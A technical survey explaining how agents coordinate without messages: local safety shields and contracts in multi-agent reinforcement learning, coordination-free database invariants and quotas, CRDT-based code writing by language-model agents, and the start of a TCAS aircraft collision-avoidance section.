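In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022) show how to split a central shield into one local shield per agent, so that the agents need no messages once the design is finished. The local shields must satisfy the product condition, which Melcer and colleagues call being "Cartesian". Each agent must also be able to work out which list of permitted actions applies next, which can be difficult if the shield has a memory. For example, the next list might depend on whether another agent has just opened a valve. If water sometimes fails to flow through an open valve, an agent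 that sees no water can't tell whether the valve is closed, so it doesn't know which list to use.

The splitting algorithm starts from any safe joint action and tries to add individual actions one at a time. It accepts an action only if every new combination is safe and leaves no doubt about the next list. In the row of cells, it might start with both agents staying and proceed as follows:

- Blue may also move left, because that is safe if orange stays.
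- Blue may not move right, because it would hit orange if orange stays.
- Orange may not move left, because it would hit blue if blue stays.
- Orange may also move right, because that is safe whether blue stays or moves left.

Blue's permitted set is now {left, stay} and orange's is {stay, right}. All four combinations are safe, but the central shield allowed six. In the missing two, both agents move in the same direction, one close behind the other. If the algorithm had started with both agents moving left, it would have permitted blue only that move and orange all three. Melcer and colleagues describe this as giving one agent the right of way. The algorithm's starting point and order are arbitrary and don't depend on rewards, so it may give the right of way to the agent that benefits less from it.

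When all agents observe the same facts about safety, a central shield can always be split into local shields, because the designer can prescribe one safe joint action for each situation. That would leave the agents nothing to choose. In the tests of Melcer and colleagues, however, the algorithm's local shields kept most of the actions that the central shield allowed, and agents learned to perform about as well under either. Melcer (2024) reports no collisions during training or evaluation on grids, including a task where agents have momentum, compared with thousands during training without a shield.

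All of this assumes the designer has a model and a definition of safety. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis propose learning the shield itself when neither is available. Their method is for cooperating agents that can see the full state.

### How separate permissions lose the best action

Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a smaller example to show what separate permissions can cost. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe joint action is (1,1). One can picture two robots at a lift that holds one of them, where 1 means "enter" and 0 means "wait". The set of safe joint actions is

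$$S = \{(0,0),\ (1,0),\ (0,1)\}$$

Suppose the team earns 10 if only agent 1 enters, 6 if only agent 2 enters, and 2 if both wait. (Adalat and colleagues specify only that the first outcome is best.) A central shield allows all three of these safe joint actions, so the team can earn 10.

Now suppose that each agent gets its own shield, which permits an action only if it is safe against everything the other agent could do. Neither agent may play 1, because the other might also play 1. Both permitted sets shrink to {0}, so the only joint action left is (0,0), in which the robots wait outside an empty lift and earn 2.

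The remedy is a promise. If agent 2 always plays 0, agent 1 can safely play either 0 or 1. The permitted sets become {0,1} and {0}, and their product is

$$\{0,1\} \times \{0\} = \{(0,0),\ (1,0)\} \subseteq S$$

This makes (1,0) available again without allowing (1,1), so the team can once more earn 10. The robots still don't exchange messages, because agent 2's own shield enforces the promise.

The product condition alone would not have forced the robots to wait. Both {0,1} × {0} and {0} × {0,1} satisfy it, and the splitting algorithm of Melcer and colleagues, starting from (0,0), would find one of them, depending on which agent it considered first. The loss comes from guarding against actions that the other agent's shield could have ruled out. With the promise, the team also gets the product that contains the better action, whereas considering the agents in an arbitrary order might have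 left it with 6.

As in the corridor, some loss remains even with the best rule, because any product of permitted sets that contains both (1,0) and (0,1) also contains (1,1). When agent 2 has the more urgent delivery and both agents can see this, their permitted sets can change accordingly. But if only agent 2 knows, it will have to wait under a fixed promise.

### How a contract works

Adalat and colleagues build their method on *contracts*. A contract is a set of promises, one per agent, and each agent may rely on the others' promises. The promises are formulas in a part of linear temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of states. This part can express that something always holds, holds at the next step, or holds until something else happens. Any violation of such a formula, for example "the two robots are never in the lift together", shows up after a finite number of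 steps. Each agent's promise may mention only the facts assigned to that agent.

A contract has to pass two checks. The promises must together imply the global safety rule Φ:

$$\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2 \wedge \dots \wedge \varphi_n \Rightarrow \Phi$$

In the lift example, agent 2's promise is "always play 0", and agent 1's can be empty. Together, these promises imply that (1,1) never happens. If agent 2 promised to play 0 only at the next step, the contract would fail this check, because (1,1) could happen later.

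The agents must also be able to keep their promises. To check this, software adds a small monitor for each promise, which records whether the agent has broken it. It then starts with the set *W* of all combined states of the world and the monitors, and removes any state where an agent has already broken a promise. It also removes a state *s* unless it can find a non-empty permitted set *R*ᵢ for each agent such that

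$$\mathrm{Next}(s,a) \subseteq W \quad \text{for every } a \in R_1 \times R_2 \times \dots \times R_n$$

Next(*s*, *a*) is the set of states that could follow *s* if the agents take joint action *a*. Removing one state can make others fail the test, so the software repeats the process until there are no more states to remove. If the initial state is still in *W*, the software certifies the contract. The permitted sets it finds along the way become the agents' local shields. This extends the product condition to future states, because a joint action counts as safe only if it leads to states where the agents can go on keeping their promises.

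Such a contract allows two agents to rely on each other, which looks like circular reasoning. They may need to do so in Level-Based Foraging, one of the test environments, where two agents have to pick up an item too heavy for either alone and the safety rule forbids failed attempts. Each agent can lift safely only if the other lifts at the same moment. Suppose a designer proved only that each agent keeps its promise if the other does. This would be true even if both agents broke their promises, so it would not prove that either agent keeps its promise.

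Certification avoids this gap by checking all the promises together, one step at a time. At the start, nobody has broken a promise. If nobody has broken one by a given moment, the system is in a state in *W*, and each agent picks an action from its permitted set. The software has already checked that every combination of these actions leads back into *W*, so nobody will have broken a promise one step later either. By induction, all the promises and the global rule hold throughout, and neither agent's promise has to be proved before the other's.

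In the foraging example, a shield that guards against every possible action of the teammate can never permit lifting. To allow a joint lift, both agents' permitted sets must contain only "lift" at that moment, since any alternative for one agent could make the other fail. A contract can therefore help the team by limiting its members' choices. Adalat and colleagues note that stricter contracts may also make coordination easier to learn.

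At run time, each agent must know which contract is in force and be able to compute its own set of permitted moves from what it has observed. It doesn't need to reconstruct the other agents' sets.

### Choosing among contracts

Many contracts may be certified, and the one that looks safest may not produce the highest team reward. Before training, the software lists candidate contracts, up to a fixed number and formula length, and keeps those that pass both checks. During training, a selection algorithm tries each certified contract for several episodes and records the average team reward. It then favours contracts with high recent averages, usually with a bonus for those it has tried less often. It gives older results less weight because the agents are still learning, so a contract that produced little reward at first may produce more later.

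Every contract on the list is safe, so the selection algorithm can make poor choices without causing an accident. Adalat and colleagues prove this for agents that switch contracts only between episodes, when the system returns to a starting state that the new contract covers. The agents need to communicate only between episodes, when they must agree on the new contract and may also have to exchange their average rewards.

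Adalat and colleagues also prove that agents following a contract can get as much reward as under a central shield, provided the contract permits the best safe policy. In the extreme case, the contract permits each agent only its part of the best joint action in every state, which makes it a complete plan written in advance. The list may not include such a contract, and even if it does, the selection algorithm may not choose it.

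### Promises in a fixed order

*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) avoids circular reasoning by putting the agents in order. Each agent may rely only on the guarantees of agents earlier in the order, so the first agent relies on none. The proof then takes the agents one at a time in that order.

The main example is a column of cars that must keep a distance of more than 0 and less than 200 metres between neighbours. Every car except the lead car has a learning agent, which sees its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. For most of these cars, a shield that only watches the car in front is impossible. A car can't stop the one behind from running into it, and a collision brings both to a standstill, after which neither can control the gap ahead. The shield therefore has to rely on the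 assumption that the car behind won't cause a collision. The rearmost car needs no such assumption, so the reasoning starts there and moves forward. Brorholt and colleagues observe that human drivers reason in the same way.

The local shields took far less time to compute. For a column of three cars, Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing the central shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3 per cent complete. When they reduced the maximum distance from 200 to 50, the central shield took 78 minutes and the local ones took 3 seconds. With the full distance of 200, a local shield took 6.5 seconds, and the same design could serve every learning car in a column of ten.

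Shields that prevent rear-end collisions also simplify learning. Each car then depends only on the traffic ahead, so the agents can learn one after another, starting nearest the front. Brorholt and colleagues scored each policy by adding up the gaps between cars, so lower is better. With ten cars, shielded agents that acted at random scored 71,871, and those that learned in sequence scored 26,435. A single shielded controller for all the cars did barely better than random, probably because it had too many combinations to explore. Agents trained without shields by a standard method had the best score, 16,854, because they drove very close together at the risk of crashing.

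In a simulated chemical plant with ten production units, learning in sequence also beat the shielded central controller, with a cost of 172 against 292. A controller with all the agents' information can in principle do at least as well as separate agents, but this one had over a billion joint actions to choose from and didn't learn to use its advantage.

A fixed order can't accommodate the two foragers, because each needs the other's promise. The contracts of Adalat and colleagues can handle this case. Brorholt and colleagues wrote the promises by hand and describe finding them as an art, whereas Adalat and colleagues search for them automatically. However, a fixed order scales better, because each shield needs only the part of the world that its agent observes. Certifying a whole contract at once requires a model of the full state and all the monitors, which limits how many agents a contract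 can cover.

### Results in six environments

Adalat and colleagues tested their method in six environments, with 15 variants of learning algorithms. Eight variants had no shield, five had ordinary shields and two had contracts. They ran each setting three times, for a million steps per run. The largest task had three learning agents.

| Environment | Safety rule | Contracts examined | Contracts certified |
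|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | Cars keep a safe gap | 12,001 | 22 |
| Connector | Agents keep reserved routes clear | 4,097 | 81 |
| Flatland | Trains never deadlock | 4,097 | 337 |
| Level-Based Foraging | Nobody makes a failed attempt to load | 4,097 | 390 |
| RWARE (a warehouse) | Empty robots make way for robots with requested shelves | 1,369 | 16 |
| Pressure Plate | The runner can return through the doors until it reaches the goal | 2 | 1 |

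In Connector, RWARE and Pressure Plate, no set of local shields could enforce the rule if each shield had to guard against every possible action of the teammates. In Connector, for example, an agent cannot force a teammate off its reserved route. In Pressure Plate, two agents stand on plates to hold doors open while a third, the runner, goes through. The runner's shield can let it through if the holders promise to stay where they are, but otherwise has to keep it away from the doors.

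In the other three environments, ordinary local shields were possible, but agents with contracts earned higher rewards. Their rewards approached those of a central controller with a central shield, which Adalat and colleagues used as an upper benchmark. Selecting contracts added no appreciable training time, apart from compiling the list beforehand.

These results show that promises are better than separate shields designed for the worst case. They don't show how much promises add to a good split of a central shield, because none of the 15 variants used the algorithm of Melcer and colleagues. That algorithm starts from a jointly safe action, so it probably wouldn't have got stuck in the same places. The Pressure Plate result also provides little evidence about automatic search, since the software examined only two contracts there and certified one.

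### When the agents see different things

The first local shields of Melcer and colleagues relied on every agent observing the same facts about safety. If one agent sees less, several states may look the same to it, and its shield can permit only the actions that are acceptable in all of them. If *R*ᵢ(*s*) is agent *i*'s permitted set in state *s*, its permitted set after observation *o* is

$$D_i(o) = \bigcap_{s \text{ consistent with } o} R_i(s)$$

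This intersection can be empty. Melcer and colleagues illustrate the problem with two agents that must choose the same action in one state and opposite actions in another. Only agent 1 can tell the states apart, so it has to be the one that adapts. If the designer makes agent 1 always choose action A, agent 2 must choose A in the first state and B in the second. But agent 2 doesn't know which state it is in, so no action is safe for it. If agent 2 always chooses A instead, agent 1 can choose A in the first state and B in the second.

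With many states, a designer has to make such choices for all of them together. Melcer and colleagues translate the problem into one long logical formula and give it to a SAT solver, a program that solves problems like 3-SAT. When agents have different observations, the problem is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can always determine whether suitable local shields exist. Their method always finishes, but when it reports failure, a solution may still exist.

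An agent that sees little can still use what it remembers. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) starts with two agents that can't see their surroundings at all. A shield based only on the current observation is useless here because the observation never changes. But the starting position is known, so the designer can write a schedule of three safe positions that takes both agents to their targets. Each local shield tracks the step and permits only moves that fit the schedule, so the agents coordinate by timing instead of messages.

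In more general cases, the designer describes safe behaviour as a process with branches and loops. Software turns this description into a local shield that keeps a list of the situations the agent could be in, given its observations so far, and permits the actions that are safe in all of them.

### How far an agent has to see

Yang and Yoshida tested two such shields on small grids with obstacles, where each agent tries to reach its own target. Two agents collide if they end up in the same cell. Each agent knows the rough direction of its target and sees the cells within a certain distance. The strict shield applies one rule to all situations and often makes the agents stay put. The less restrictive shield has a separate branch for each combination of observations. The agents chose at random from the moves the shield permitted, so that the shields could be tested independently of any learned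 skill.

On a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles, two agents without a shield collided in 72.7% of runs and reached their targets in 27.3%. With either the strict or the less restrictive shield, they never collided. Under the strict shield, they reached their targets in only about 5% of runs, regardless of how far they could see. Under the less restrictive shield, they reached their targets in 90.6% of runs if they could see one cell away and 29.5% if they could see nothing.

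| Grid and number of agents | Sight in cells | Collisions without a shield | Targets reached, strict shield | Targets reached, less restrictive shield | Shield failures, less restrictive shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4, two agents | 0 | 0.727 | 0.046 | 0.295 | 0.325 |
| 4 × 4, two agents | 1 | 0.727 | 0.055 | 0.906 | 0 |
| 4 × 4, two agents | 2 | 0.727 | 0.051 | 0.929 | 0 |
| 3 × 3, three agents | 1 | 0.986 | 0.017 | 0.292 | 0.363 |
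| 4 × 4, three agents | 1 | 0.969 | 0.006 | 0.256 | 0.414 |
| 4 × 4, three agents | 2 | 0.969 | 0.009 | 0.533 | 0.022 |

A third agent makes the task much harder. On the 4 × 4 grid with a sight range of one cell, two agents reach their targets in 90.6% of runs, but three agents do so in only 25.6%. A range of two cells raises the three-agent figure to 53.3%. Collisions stay at zero throughout, but with limited sight the shields can permit fewer moves.

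A *shield failure* occurs when the shield can't offer an agent any action that is guaranteed to be safe. With three agents and sight of one cell on the 4 × 4 grid, the less restrictive shield failed in 41.4% of runs. The strict shield never failed, probably because agents that all stay put cannot collide. The less restrictive shield chooses the largest product of permitted sets for each situation separately. In one situation, that product may let a neighbour enter an agent's cell, so the agent has to leave. If leaving may be unsafe in another situation that looks the same to the agent, the two lists of permitted actions share no action.

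A failed shield is a safety problem even in a run without a collision. The robot can't simply stop, because another robot's shield may depend on it moving. Yang and Yoshida suggest using a SAT solver to choose the products for different situations together, as Melcer and colleagues do. This could prevent some of the failures, but not those caused by agents seeing too little.

Yang and Yoshida also trained two agents on a 3 × 3 grid, each with sight of one cell. Without a shield, collisions became rarer during training but did not disappear, even when the agents were penalized for them. Agents with the less restrictive shield never collided and reached their targets most often. Whether they trained with the shield or received it afterwards made little difference. Under the strict shield, training barely helped because the agents had so few moves to choose from.

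Agents can get some of the missing information by communicating only when they are close to each other. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues proposed shields that each cover a part of the environment, with agents joining and leaving as they move. In *Tackling Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Shielding (Student Abstract)*, the shields merge and split as the situation changes. Two robots can then act separately when far apart and coordinate their choices only when they meet. According to Brorholt and colleagues, shields tied to parts of the environment save little computation if many agents meet at once. They also object that an existing version of dynamic shielding checks only a fixed number of steps ahead, so it can't guarantee that the agents will still have a safe move after that.

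## Database copies that act without consulting each other

Copies of a database may carry out thousands of operations before they exchange updates. A bank, for example, might keep a copy of its accounts in each of several cities so that customers get quick answers and a broken cable doesn't close a branch. Each copy then acts on records that are partly out of date, because they lack any changes made at the other copies since their last contact. Even so, the copies must together maintain an *invariant*, a property that must hold in every state of the system, such as "no balance is negative".

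The standard safeguard is for a copy to check with the others before it completes an operation. In *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems*, Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014) calculated how slow this gets over long distances. If servers in Virginia and Oregon have to agree on every change to a record, they can make about 12 changes to it per second. With servers in eight locations around the world, the limit is about two. If the connection between servers fails, they may have to wait until someone repairs it. Bailis and colleagues call this waiting *coordination* and asked which operations are safe without it.

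### The merge test

A *transaction* is a group of operations that a database carries out as a unit, such as checking a balance and recording a withdrawal. It either commits, which makes its changes permanent, or aborts, which cancels them. A *merge* combines the states of two copies. In the basic model, the merged state contains every record that appears in either copy. A state is *valid* if it satisfies the invariant, and *reachable* if transactions and merges can produce it from the initial state without passing through an invalid state.

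A set of transactions is *invariant confluent* if any two reachable states *S*₁ and *S*₂ that developed from a common earlier state merge into a valid one:

$$I(S_1 \sqcup S_2) = \text{true}$$

Here *I* is the invariant and ⊔ is the merge. Bailis and colleagues prove that a database can meet all of the following conditions exactly when its transactions are invariant confluent:

- **Validity:** Every copy satisfies the invariant at all times.
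- **Availability:** A copy commits every transaction it receives, unless the transaction itself calls for an abort or would make that copy's state invalid.
- **Convergence:** Copies that can communicate eventually hold the same data once new changes stop.
- **Freedom from coordination:** Whether a transaction commits depends only on the state of the copy where it runs.

Without the availability condition, a database could stay valid by refusing every transaction. Without convergence, it could do so by never comparing its copies.

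One direction of the proof uses a simple design in which each copy runs a transaction on its own state and commits it only if the result is valid. The copies exchange and merge their states whenever they can. Every state that arises this way is reachable, so if the transactions are invariant confluent, every merge produces a valid state.

For the other direction, suppose the transactions are not invariant confluent. Then two valid states, *S*₁ and *S*₂, can be reached from a common earlier state but merge into an invalid one. Two servers start in that earlier state and lose their connection. One receives the transactions that lead to *S*₁, and the other receives those that lead to *S*₂. Neither server can detect whether the other is active, so each must commit its transactions, as availability would require if the other were idle. When the connection returns, convergence requires the servers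 to merge their states, and the merged state breaks the invariant. A database therefore cannot meet all four conditions for these transactions.

This is close to the product condition, but it applies to whole histories instead of single moves. Every combination of histories that the copies would accept separately has to be safe. The main difference is that availability fixes each copy's permitted set in advance as everything that looks valid locally. If some combinations are unsafe, the designer can still make the permitted sets smaller.

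### Two branches and one account

Suppose an account holds 100, its balance must not fall below zero, and the line between the bank's two branches is down. Each branch receives a request to withdraw 60, finds 100 in its own copy, and pays. Both copies now show a valid balance of 40. When the line comes back, the copies combine their lists of withdrawals, and the merged balance is

$$100 - 60 - 60 = -20$$

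Withdrawals are therefore not invariant confluent under this rule. Deposits are, because combining two lists of deposits can't push the balance below zero.

The outcome depends on how the copies merge. If they kept only the most recent balance, both would show 40 afterwards. The invariant would appear to hold, although the bank had paid out 120 from an account of 100. Bailis and colleagues mention lost updates like this as a reason to merge changes instead of totals. The example also shows that the theorem covers only the invariants someone has written down. For developers who can't list all their invariants, Bailis and colleagues recommend *serializable* transactions, which require more coordination but always have the same result as running the transactions one at a time in some order.

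### Quotas

The bank can repair the example by giving each branch a quota of 50. If the branches withdraw *w*₁ and *w*₂ in total, neither amount can exceed 50, so

$$100 - w_1 - w_2 \geq 100 - 50 - 50 = 0$$

As long as each branch stays within its quota, the balance never falls below zero, however long the line is down. Each branch can rely on the other to stay within its limit, just as shielded agents can rely on each other's promises. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the branches now enforce a stricter rule, "no branch exceeds its quota", which is invariant confluent and implies the original rule.

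The drawback is that the branch has to refuse a customer who asks for 60, even if the other branch has paid out nothing and the full 100 is still in the account. A central office that saw every transaction would approve the withdrawal.

Quotas rule out a larger share of the safe combinations of withdrawals as the number of branches grows. If each branch's total withdrawals are plotted on a separate axis, the safe combinations for two branches fill a triangle, and quotas of 50 allow only a square that covers half of it. With five branches, quotas of 20 allow less than 4 per cent of the safe combinations. Customers who make small withdrawals may never notice, since a quota matters only when a branch has nearly used it up.

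This repair comes from the escrow method, which O'Neil's *Escrow Transactional Method* (1986) developed for "hot-spot" fields, such as the quantity of a product in stock, that many transactions raise or lower at the same time. A more recent version, the Bounded Counter, is a *conflict-free replicated data type* (CRDT), whose copies reach the same state once they have received the same updates, in any order. *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (2018) gives the rule that, for a counter that must not go negative, the copies' allowed decrements must not add up to more than the counter's value. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (2015) also covers other minimums. If a counter stands at 40 and must stay at 10 or above, the copies have 30 decrements to share.

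A branch that runs low can ask another for part of its quota. Bailis and colleagues describe five servers that may each pay out 20 from a balance of 100 and that coordinate only to refill their quotas. If a branch deducts 10 from its own quota before offering that amount to another, the quotas never add up to more than the balance. A lost message leaves the 10 unused for a while, but it can't cause an overdraft. The branches don't face the generals' problem, since neither has to know that the other has acted. They still have to communicate, so a branch that runs out while the line is down must turn customers away.

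The same method works for software agents that spend from a common budget. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) assigns each unit of the budget to one agent before anyone spends it, and adds records of who delegated what to whom.

### Which constraints pass

Bailis and colleagues applied the merge test to constraints that databases commonly enforce. The answer depends on the combination of constraint and operation:

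| Constraint | Operation | Safe without coordination? |
|---|---|---|
| A field never contains a forbidden value | Any change | Yes |
| No two records have the same ID | A copy chooses any unused ID from its own range | Yes |
| No two records have the same ID | A user asks for a specific ID | No |
| IDs run in sequence | Add a record | No |
| Every employee's department exists | Add an employee | Yes |
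| Every employee's department exists | Delete a department | No |
| Every employee's department exists | Delete a department and all its employees | Yes |
| A stored total matches the records behind it | Update the records and the total | Yes |
| A number stays above a minimum | Increase it | Yes |
| A number stays above a minimum | Decrease it | No |
| A list has a fixed size | Change the list | No |

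If users choose the IDs, two copies can give the same ID to different people. In the paper's example, one copy assigns ID 5 to Stan while another assigns it to Mary. Each copy is valid on its own, but the merged database has two people with the same ID. If the copies may choose the IDs themselves, one can issue only odd numbers and the other only even ones. This divides the IDs the way quotas divide the money, but it is less restrictive because the numbers don't run out.

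Deleting a department can break the invariant that every employee belongs to an existing department, because another copy of the database may be adding an employee to that department at the same moment. If the deletion also covers all the department's employees, the merge can delete the new employee's record too. The invariant then holds, although whoever added the employee may be surprised to find the record gone.

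### Ten of twelve invariants

Bailis and colleagues also examined TPC-C, a standard benchmark that simulates a wholesale supplier's order processing. Ten of its twelve invariants need no coordination. Seven of these require totals to match the entries they are computed from, and three concern links between records. The other two need it because they require order numbers within each sales district to run in sequence.

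Bailis and colleagues' prototype still satisfies all twelve. It processes each order under a temporary ID and assigns the real number just before the transaction commits, by incrementing a counter on a single server. Transactions may wait briefly for that counter, but never for servers to agree. This waiting took up 0.19 per cent of the processing time.

On 200 servers, the prototype handled 12.7 million new orders per second. Bailis and colleagues call this a 25-fold improvement over prior results, because they knew of no other multi-server system that had followed the benchmark's rules and exceeded 500,000. The earlier systems ran on different hardware, so the factor doesn't isolate the effect of avoiding coordination. In a fairer comparison on eight servers, the prototype reached 640,000 orders per second, while a version that locked records across servers levelled off at 40,000, a 16-fold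 difference. The locking version reached 87,000 when the load was spread over more warehouses, because fewer orders then competed for the same records.

The experiment measured only part of what the theorem covers. The prototype divided its data among the servers and gave each record a master server, so it didn't test copies of the same account that diverge and later merge. The choice of benchmark also matters, because nine of the 14 other workloads that Bailis and colleagues examined declared no relevant constraints. The researchers thought those specifications were probably incomplete.

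### Conclusions that later news can't overturn

In *Keeping CALM*, Hellerstein and Alvaro (2019) use two tasks to explain a related theorem about the answers that a distributed program computes. In the first, several machines look for a deadlock, in this case a circle of transactions waiting for each other. Each machine has a record of only some of the links. A machine that finds a complete circle can announce the deadlock immediately, because additional links can't break the circle.

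In the other task, the machines look for garbage, meaning stored objects that the program can no longer reach. A machine with no record of a path to an object can't safely delete it, because another machine may have a record of one. It first has to check that it has received all the relevant information, which requires coordination.

Deadlock detection is *monotonic*: more input can add to the output but never remove anything from it. If *P*(*S*) is the output of a program *P* for input *S*, then

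$$S \subseteq T \;\Rightarrow\; P(S) \subseteq P(T)$$

The CALM theorem (short for "consistency as logical monotonicity") states that a program has a consistent, coordination-free distributed implementation if and only if the program is monotonic. An implementation is consistent if its result doesn't depend on the order or timing of messages.

If a program is monotonic, each machine can output whatever follows from the data it has. None of this output will need correcting, and the machines reach the same result once all the data has arrived. The converse, that only monotonic programs can run without coordination, is harder to prove because machines may also need to exchange messages to share data. Ameloot and colleagues, who proved the theorem for a formal model of database programs, therefore asked which programs require messages however the data is distributed. Garbage collection is one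 example, because even a machine that holds all the data has to query the others to find out whether they have any more.

In the bank example, "this account can cover 60" is not a monotonic conclusion, because news of another withdrawal can overturn it. With a quota, news from the other branch can't affect the decision.

Bailis and colleagues left open how their theorem relates to CALM. In *Complete CALM*, Hellerstein (2026) extends CALM to systems that may give several acceptable answers and proves that invariant confluence is a special case. Roughly, the extended condition requires any answers given on partial information to have a common acceptable continuation. If two copies each create an employee with ID 7, each resulting state is acceptable, but no acceptable state contains both employees, so the condition fails.

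Hellerstein also explains why some irrevocable choices need no coordination. A voter who chooses one candidate rules out voting for the other, but one person's ballot can't conflict with someone else's, so each voter can choose alone. Quotas likewise let each branch decide on withdrawals alone, because it decides only about its own share.

### The copies do pool what they know

Unlike robots with permanently private maps, the database copies exchange their states and combine them into one, but only after acting. Freedom from coordination means only that no copy waits for the others before it commits a transaction. The copies also share the invariants and the method of merging, both of which someone has to define in advance.

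A copy can make a mistake by acting before the states are merged, even when all the copies are certain to agree in the end. For example, an online shopping cart can store added and deleted items as two growing lists, which its copies can merge in any sequence. But if a copy processes a checkout request before it has received all of the customer's changes, the order will be wrong. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe a solution in which the customer's browser sends a list of all earlier changes with the checkout request, and the copy waits until it has received them.

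Some businesses accept occasional violations and make up for them afterward. A shop may sell an item that has just gone out of stock, then send the customer an apology and a coupon. Hellerstein and Alvaro note that this can be more practical than connecting the sales and inventory systems closely enough to prevent the error. This approach can't undo a collision between two robots.

### Language-model agents writing one program

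*CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) used a CRDT to let several language-model agents write a program together. One agent first writes an outline with gaps marked "TODO", and up to five others then fill the gaps at the same time in a shared document. They don't send each other messages, but they see each other's edits and are supposed to adapt to them. These agents share much more information than the bank's branches do, though each still works from a copy that may be slightly out of date.

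Pugachev added a claim rule to stop two agents from filling the same gap. An agent writes its name next to a gap, waits 50 milliseconds, and checks whether its name is still there. If two agents claim the gap at once, the CRDT keeps the same name in every copy. Pugachev concludes that at most one agent can succeed.

That conclusion holds only if the claims arrive before the agents check. The paper reports a median update delay of 50 milliseconds, with 5 per cent of updates taking 200 milliseconds or more, although it also mentions synchronisation in under 10 milliseconds for the test setup. Suppose two agents claim a gap at the same moment and their updates take 200 milliseconds. If they check after 50 milliseconds, each still sees its own name and starts work. The rule is safe only if agents wait longer than the longest possible delay.

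Pugachev tested the system on six small web applications, with the agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each application had 50 runs with agents working in parallel and 50 with agents working one after another, for 600 runs in total.

| Application | Time in sequence (seconds) | Time in parallel (seconds) | Change in time | Change in code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 45.5 | 35.9 | −21.1% | −11% |
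| Registration form | 56.1 | 52.2 | −7.1% | +10% |
| Markdown editor | 69.3 | 64.3 | −7.2% | −12% |
| Pomodoro timer | 56.3 | 76.5 | +35.9% | +82% |
| Dashboard | 64.4 | 83.2 | +29.1% | +98% |
| Algorithm visualizer | 66.4 | 92.6 | +39.4% | +189% |

Working in parallel took 13.1 per cent longer on average. The three applications that slowed down were those whose parts depended most on each other, though Pugachev judged their dependence only after the code had been written. The parallel agents also wrote far more code for these three. Per 1,000 characters, parallel work was faster for five of the six applications, so Pugachev attributes the slowdowns to the extra code and not to poor coordination.

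This explanation is incomplete, since working separately may have led the agents to write the extra code. Some of that code was probably useful, because scores for the programs' performance rose by 25 per cent. But scores for code quality fell by 7.7 per cent and those for accessibility by 5.6 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave all these scores, and no human reviewers checked them. Both kinds of run used the shared document, so the experiment can't show whether a CRDT works better than locks or messages.

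The copies of the document always converged and no merge failed, but the merged code sometimes contained conflicts of meaning, such as two declarations of the same name or a function that received the wrong type of data. Pugachev estimates that this happened in 5 to 10 per cent of runs, based on an inspection of 60. The paper also gives rates of 20 per cent for simple tasks and 80 per cent for complex ones, which can't both be right if the overall rate is at most 10 per cent, so the true frequency is unclear.

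A duplicate declaration is the same problem as Stan and Mary's duplicate ID. Each agent's code may be valid by itself, but the CRDT only merges characters and doesn't enforce unique names. Giving each agent its own prefix for new names would prevent this, just as separate ranges prevent duplicate IDs. Mismatched types would need a different remedy, such as an outline, written before the agents start to fill the gaps, that specifies what data each part must accept and return.

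## Aircraft collision avoidance and the Überlingen accident

Large airliners carry TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is about to come too close. Two aircraft on a collision course have to make compatible choices within seconds and before they act, unlike database copies, which can exchange their updates afterward. Their TCAS units coordinate these choices by exchanging radio messages that contain very little information.

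Air traffic controllers normally keep aircraft apart. TCAS is a last resort for when that fails, and it needs no ground equipment. In a 2011 booklet, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) traces its development to a collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Engineers first tried systems that needed no cooperation from the other aircraft. These proved impractical, partly because two aircraft need a reliable radio link to coordinate complementary manoeuvres. After another collision in 1986, over Cerritos, California, Congress made TCAS II compulsory for many airliners.

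### Measuring danger in seconds

Each unit builds its own picture of the traffic. It sends radio signals to nearby aircraft up to once a second, and their transponders (devices that answer these signals automatically) reply with the aircraft's altitude. The unit calculates the distance from how long the reply takes and uses its antenna to determine the direction. It can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and if a reply contains the wrong altitude, the unit's picture will be wrong too.

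The unit then estimates how many seconds remain until the aircraft are closest:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{distance}}{\text{closing speed}}$$

If two aircraft are 7 nautical miles (13 km) apart, τ is 36 seconds when they are closing at 700 knots and six minutes when they are closing at 70 knots. The unit does a similar calculation for altitude, and normally gives an alert only if both times are below a threshold. When one aircraft slowly overtakes another, τ can stay high even as the two get dangerously close, so the unit also applies minimum distances.

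The first alert is a *traffic advisory*, a spoken "traffic, traffic" that prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. The second is a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb, descend or limit the vertical speed. Earlier alerts give more protection, but more of them are unnecessary. The FAA's thresholds therefore depend on altitude:

| Own altitude (feet) | Traffic advisory (seconds before closest approach) | Resolution advisory (seconds before closest approach) | Vertical separation sought (feet) |
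|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 above ground | 20 | None | None |
| 1,000 to 2,350 above ground | 25 | 15 | 300 |
| 2,350 to 5,000 | 30 | 20 | 300 |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 40 | 25 | 350 |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | 45 | 30 | 400 |
| 20,000 to 42,000 | 48 | 35 | 600 |

To choose a direction, the unit predicts the vertical separation at the closest point if its own aircraft climbs and if it descends. It assumes the pilot will react within five seconds and reach 1,500 feet per minute. It usually picks the direction that gives more separation, but it avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if the other direction gives enough.

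### Exchanging a restriction

If both aircraft have TCAS II, the first unit to detect a threat selects a direction and sends the other unit a restriction. If it selects a climb, it restricts the other unit to downward advisories and repeats this message every second while its own advisory lasts. It doesn't send its model of the traffic or its predictions. The other unit uses its own estimates to determine how strong its downward advisory should be.

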